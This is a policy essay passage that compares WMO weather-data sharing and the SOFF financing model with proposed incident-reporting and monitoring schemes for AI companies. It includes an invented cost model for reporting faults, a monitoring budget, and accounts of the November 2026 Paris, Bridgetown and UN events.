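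In the early 1990s commercial pressure threatened this exchange. Several European governments wanted their weather services to earn money by selling data. American agencies gave theirs away, and private firms could use one country's free data to compete with another country's weather service. The WMO's members settled the dispute in 1995 with *Resolution 40*, which required countries to share, without charge or restriction, the *essential* data that forecasters need to protect life and property. It also encouraged them to share *additional* data, but let them limit its commercial re-export.

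In 2021 the *Unified Data Policy* replaced this arrangement and extended it from weather to climate, water, oceans, ice, the composition of the air and space weather. Countries "shall" exchange *core* data freely and "should" exchange *recommended* data, with conditions if they choose. The Global Basic Observing Network sets a numerical minimum for part of the core data. In general, a country must have surface stations no more than 200 km apart that report every hour, and balloon stations no more than 500 km apart that report twice a day. The WMO can't fine a country that misses the minimum, but it monitors the data that arrive, so everyone can see which countries fall short.

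The 1995 compromise could suit AI. A core list might contain each company's monthly counts of conversations and serious incidents in each country. Commercially sensitive figures, such as usage by industry, could go on the recommended list and be released after a delay or only to approved researchers. The obvious risk is that companies and governments would argue for putting all the interesting figures on the recommended list.

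Rules alone did not help countries that could not afford the stations, so the WMO and two other UN organisations set up the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) in 2021. In the first phase, a well-equipped weather service helps a poorer one find out what is missing. In the second, SOFF gives a grant to build or repair stations. In the third, which begins once the stations work, SOFF contributes to their running costs for as long as the data reach the international system. This continued support is unusual, since many donors pay only for equipment.

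SOFF aimed to raise $200 million for its first three years, and by 2024 donors had promised roughly half. A 2021 study by the World Bank, the WMO and Britain's Met Office estimated that closing the gaps would bring benefits of more than $5 billion a year worldwide. Even a tenth of that would be more each year than SOFF sought for all three years. But the benefits are spread across every country that uses forecasts, so no single donor receives much of them.

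Most of the stations required in the poorest countries don't yet report to standard. Building a station, training its staff and connecting it takes years, so it's too early to tell whether paying for delivered data will keep stations working better than earlier aid did.

### What a company gains and loses by reporting

AI companies might not share information even when sharing would make all of them better off. In an invented example, ten companies each discover one fault a year that the others probably have too, such as a trick that makes a chatbot reveal customers' files. Reporting a fault costs a company $5 million, of which $1 million is staff time and $4 million is lawsuits and lost customers. Each of the other nine companies saves $1 million because it can fix the fault early.

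If all ten companies report, each saves $9 million and spends $5 million, a net gain of $4 million. But if everyone can read the reports, a company that stays silent while the others report saves the same $9 million and spends nothing. Each company is better off staying silent whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, none of them reports and there are no savings.

Four kinds of rule could change the calculation:

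- **Reciprocal access:** only companies that report can read the others' reports.
- **Legal protection:** nobody can use a prompt report as evidence against the company that made it, which cuts the $4 million to $1 million.
- **Payment for data:** a fund refunds the $1 million of staff time.
- **Market access:** countries stop buying from a company that concealed a fault. This would cost it $30 million, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone finds out, so the expected loss is $3 million.

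The table gives the gain from reporting compared with staying silent, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | All nine others report | Nobody else reports |
|---|---|---|
| Open access, no other rule | −5 | −5 |
| Payment for data | −4 | −4 |
| Legal protection | −2 | −2 |
| Market access | −2 | −2 |
| Reciprocal access | +4 | −5 |
| Reciprocal access and legal protection | +7 | −2 |
| Market access and legal protection | +1 | +1 |

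Reciprocal access works only once enough companies have joined. If reporting costs a company $5 million, it gains only when at least six others are in the scheme. Legal protection lowers the cost to $2 million and the number of others needed to three, so four companies would be enough to start. This supports beginning with a small group of willing companies instead of waiting for every company to join.

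Market access combined with legal protection is the only combination in the table that gives a company enough reason to report even if nobody else does. Market access alone would also be enough if the chance of discovery rose above one in six, because the expected loss would then exceed $5 million. Independent checks, such as hospital records or complaints from users, raise that chance and so make companies more willing to report, even if the checks find few faults.

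Legal protection may make it harder for an injured person to win compensation, a drawback the table leaves out. A law could limit this by protecting only the report. A court could then still order the company to hand over its logs, as it could if the company had never reported anything.

Payment barely matters to these companies, but it can determine whether a poor country surveys AI use. Suppose an annual survey costs $500,000 and brings the country $150,000 worth of better policy, while most of the benefit goes to developers and researchers abroad. The country loses $350,000 by running it. If a fund pays $400,000 once the results arrive, the country gains $50,000. Under SOFF's approach, it would get nothing for a survey it announced but never finished.

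### How AI companies differ from weather services

AI companies have less reason to share data than weather services do. An AI company's report may describe its own mistake, and its usage figures may help a rival. Most weather services are public bodies that don't compete for customers, and publishing temperature readings doesn't embarrass their countries. A weather service that stopped exchanging data would also soon issue worse forecasts, whereas an AI company can run its chatbot without its rivals' data.

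This last difference is smaller for attacks and shared faults. Someone who finds a way around one company's safeguards will often try it on others, so a warning from a rival is useful. Reciprocal access could therefore support an exchange of alerts. It would give companies much less reason to share the statistics that a monitor needs as denominators, because knowing how many people ask a competitor's chatbot for medical advice doesn't make anyone's product safer. Governments would probably have to require companies by law to report those statistics.

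The WMO's policy has a milder form of the same weakness. It binds only governments, so the private companies that now sell observations from their own small satellites can keep their data for paying customers. Weather forecasters can manage without those data because public networks supply most of what they need, but private companies hold nearly all the records of AI use.

### A rough budget

Assessment costs much less than observation. The IPCC's budget is under 10 million Swiss francs a year, because its scientists work unpaid, and the WMO's regular budget is about 70 million. Neither budget includes the stations and satellites, which cost national governments billions.

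AI monitoring would need no satellites, and its cost can be roughly estimated from guessed unit costs. A survey of 6,800 firms in each of 60 countries, at $50 a response, would cost about $20 million a year. Audits of ten large AI companies at $1 million each would add $10 million, and 50 staff at $200,000 each would add another $10 million, for a total of about $40 million. Richer countries could pay for their own surveys, so a fund like SOFF would need about $14 million to pay for surveys in 40 poorer ones. These figures leave out household surveys and long studies of learning or health, which could easily cost more than everything else together.

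Governments could share the cost through fixed contributions, as they do for the WMO. This is more stable than relying on a few donors, though a large member can still pay late or leave. Governments could also charge the AI companies. The EU charges very large online platforms to cover the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of a platform's worldwide net income. Under the same formula, an AI company that makes a loss would pay nothing, so a charge on revenue or on tokens processed would work better. The charge should be compulsory and go into a common fund, because a company that pays voluntarily can threaten to stop.

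### Paris, Bridgetown and New York

Three events in November 2026 show how much of this governments and companies might accept. On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and call rapid alert systems essential (full text in Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

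In the details, however, the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and other warning signs of serious harm. They also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and establish no common form or body to receive the alerts. They make a firmer promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format, but these evaluations test the models and not the effects of their use. None of these provisions covers an employer's hiring software or the number of people exposed to it.

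Counts of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later the Dutch government listed nine companies and nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November Macron spoke of 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification.

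Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French safety group, said that the call lacks teeth, which is a fair criticism of the text. But enough companies signed to run the small reciprocal scheme in the invented example, if they choose to set one up.

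Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. According to allAfrica (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries to put these into practice.

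The proposal is deliberately modest. According to Global Issues, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters before the meeting, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The organisers planned no negotiated text. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to uphold the one-year deadline. The summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for this. The funding discussion was mostly about computing power. Somebody would have to argue for funding statistics too, perhaps because a country can't tell whether AI is helping its farmers or patients unless it collects data.

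On 25 November a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Some countries voted against the draft for reasons other than opposition to a UN role. Japan voted against it although it helps to fund the UN panel, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before discussions had begun. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

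The vote suggests that a monitoring system run by the UN could get caught up in larger quarrels. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that China published a plan in October for AI rules centred on the UN. The American government takes nearly the opposite view. In February the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the UN panel's members, and in November the United States objected that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. But it sent Bessent to the Paris discussions, and the organisers in Bridgetown expected a senior American diplomat, so it appears willing to discuss AI risks with other governments as long as the UN doesn't take charge.

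American companies may nevertheless report to other governments if their sales depend on it. At Bridgetown, Macron proposed requiring companies to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a similar condition of sale that would let her government cut off a foreign model in an emergency. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse and lose very little. A condition shared by the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan would be much harder to refuse, and small countries could join it. But the United States might retaliate. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules his administration considered unfair to American companies.
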